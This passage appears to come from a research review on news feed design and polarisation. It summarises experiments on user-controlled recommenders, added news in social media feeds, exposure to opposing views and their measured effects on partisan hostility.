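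### When readers control the feed

Letting people adjust their own news feeds may not make the feeds more balanced. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, researchers gave one group of readers more control over a news recommender than another group. They measured the variety of the news people viewed by its entropy, which is lowest when all the articles have the same political stance and highest when they are spread evenly across stances. Variety did not differ noticeably between the groups. It also did not change noticeably in either group for the people whose news was least varied to begin with.

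This result is a problem for designs that let readers set the balance with a slider. It provides little evidence about a platform-wide list, where no reader can change the mix alone.

### More news in social media feeds

Stray and colleagues' experiment with posts predicted to appeal to both parties also had a group that received extra news. For 1,444 people, the browser extension added posts on topics that interested them from 95 credible and politically varied news sources. A control group of 2,729 people saw the platforms' normal rankings.

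The extra news significantly reduced hostility between the parties. Across all five rankings in the experiment, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. On average across the rankings, people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and knew no more about the news than the control group.

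The sample was not typical of the public. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and the extension worked only on computers. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, the analysis included 9,386, who had kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

The result applies only partly to a shared list. It suggests that people can see news from varied sources for months without becoming more hostile. But the extension added articles on topics each person already liked, and a shared list cannot suit everyone's interests. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of political variety from the effect of seeing more reliable news.

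### Can opposing views harden opinions?

The best-known evidence that exposure to the other side can backfire comes from a Twitter experiment that Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They surveyed more than 1,200 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter, and offered a random subset money to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and media organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed it became more conservative. Democrats who followed it became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

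*Improving social media for democratic discourse* suggests balancing all feeds together rather than each one separately, partly because of this danger. However, a stream of messages from political opponents is quite different from a news list that mixes both sides with reports on storms and rail strikes. The people who followed the account were also regular Twitter users who were paid to follow it.

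Other experiments have had different results. According to Stray and colleagues, a large experiment on Facebook that showed people less content from like-minded sources had no effect on polarisation. A ten-day experiment on X reduced hostility by 2.1 degrees by moving polarising posts down the feed, not by adding opposing views. Earl and colleagues cite research in which encountering conflicting views in social networks made people more politically tolerant, and other research in which it made some people more polarised. A balanced list could therefore change many readers even if its average effect across the whole audience were close to zero.

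Another ranking in Stray and colleagues' experiment showed 1,391 people posts that broke political stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative position, on the theory that people are more likely to listen to an opposing view from an ally than from an opponent. On its own, this ranking did not significantly reduce hostility, so there is still no good evidence that choosing such articles for a shared list would make its readers less hostile.
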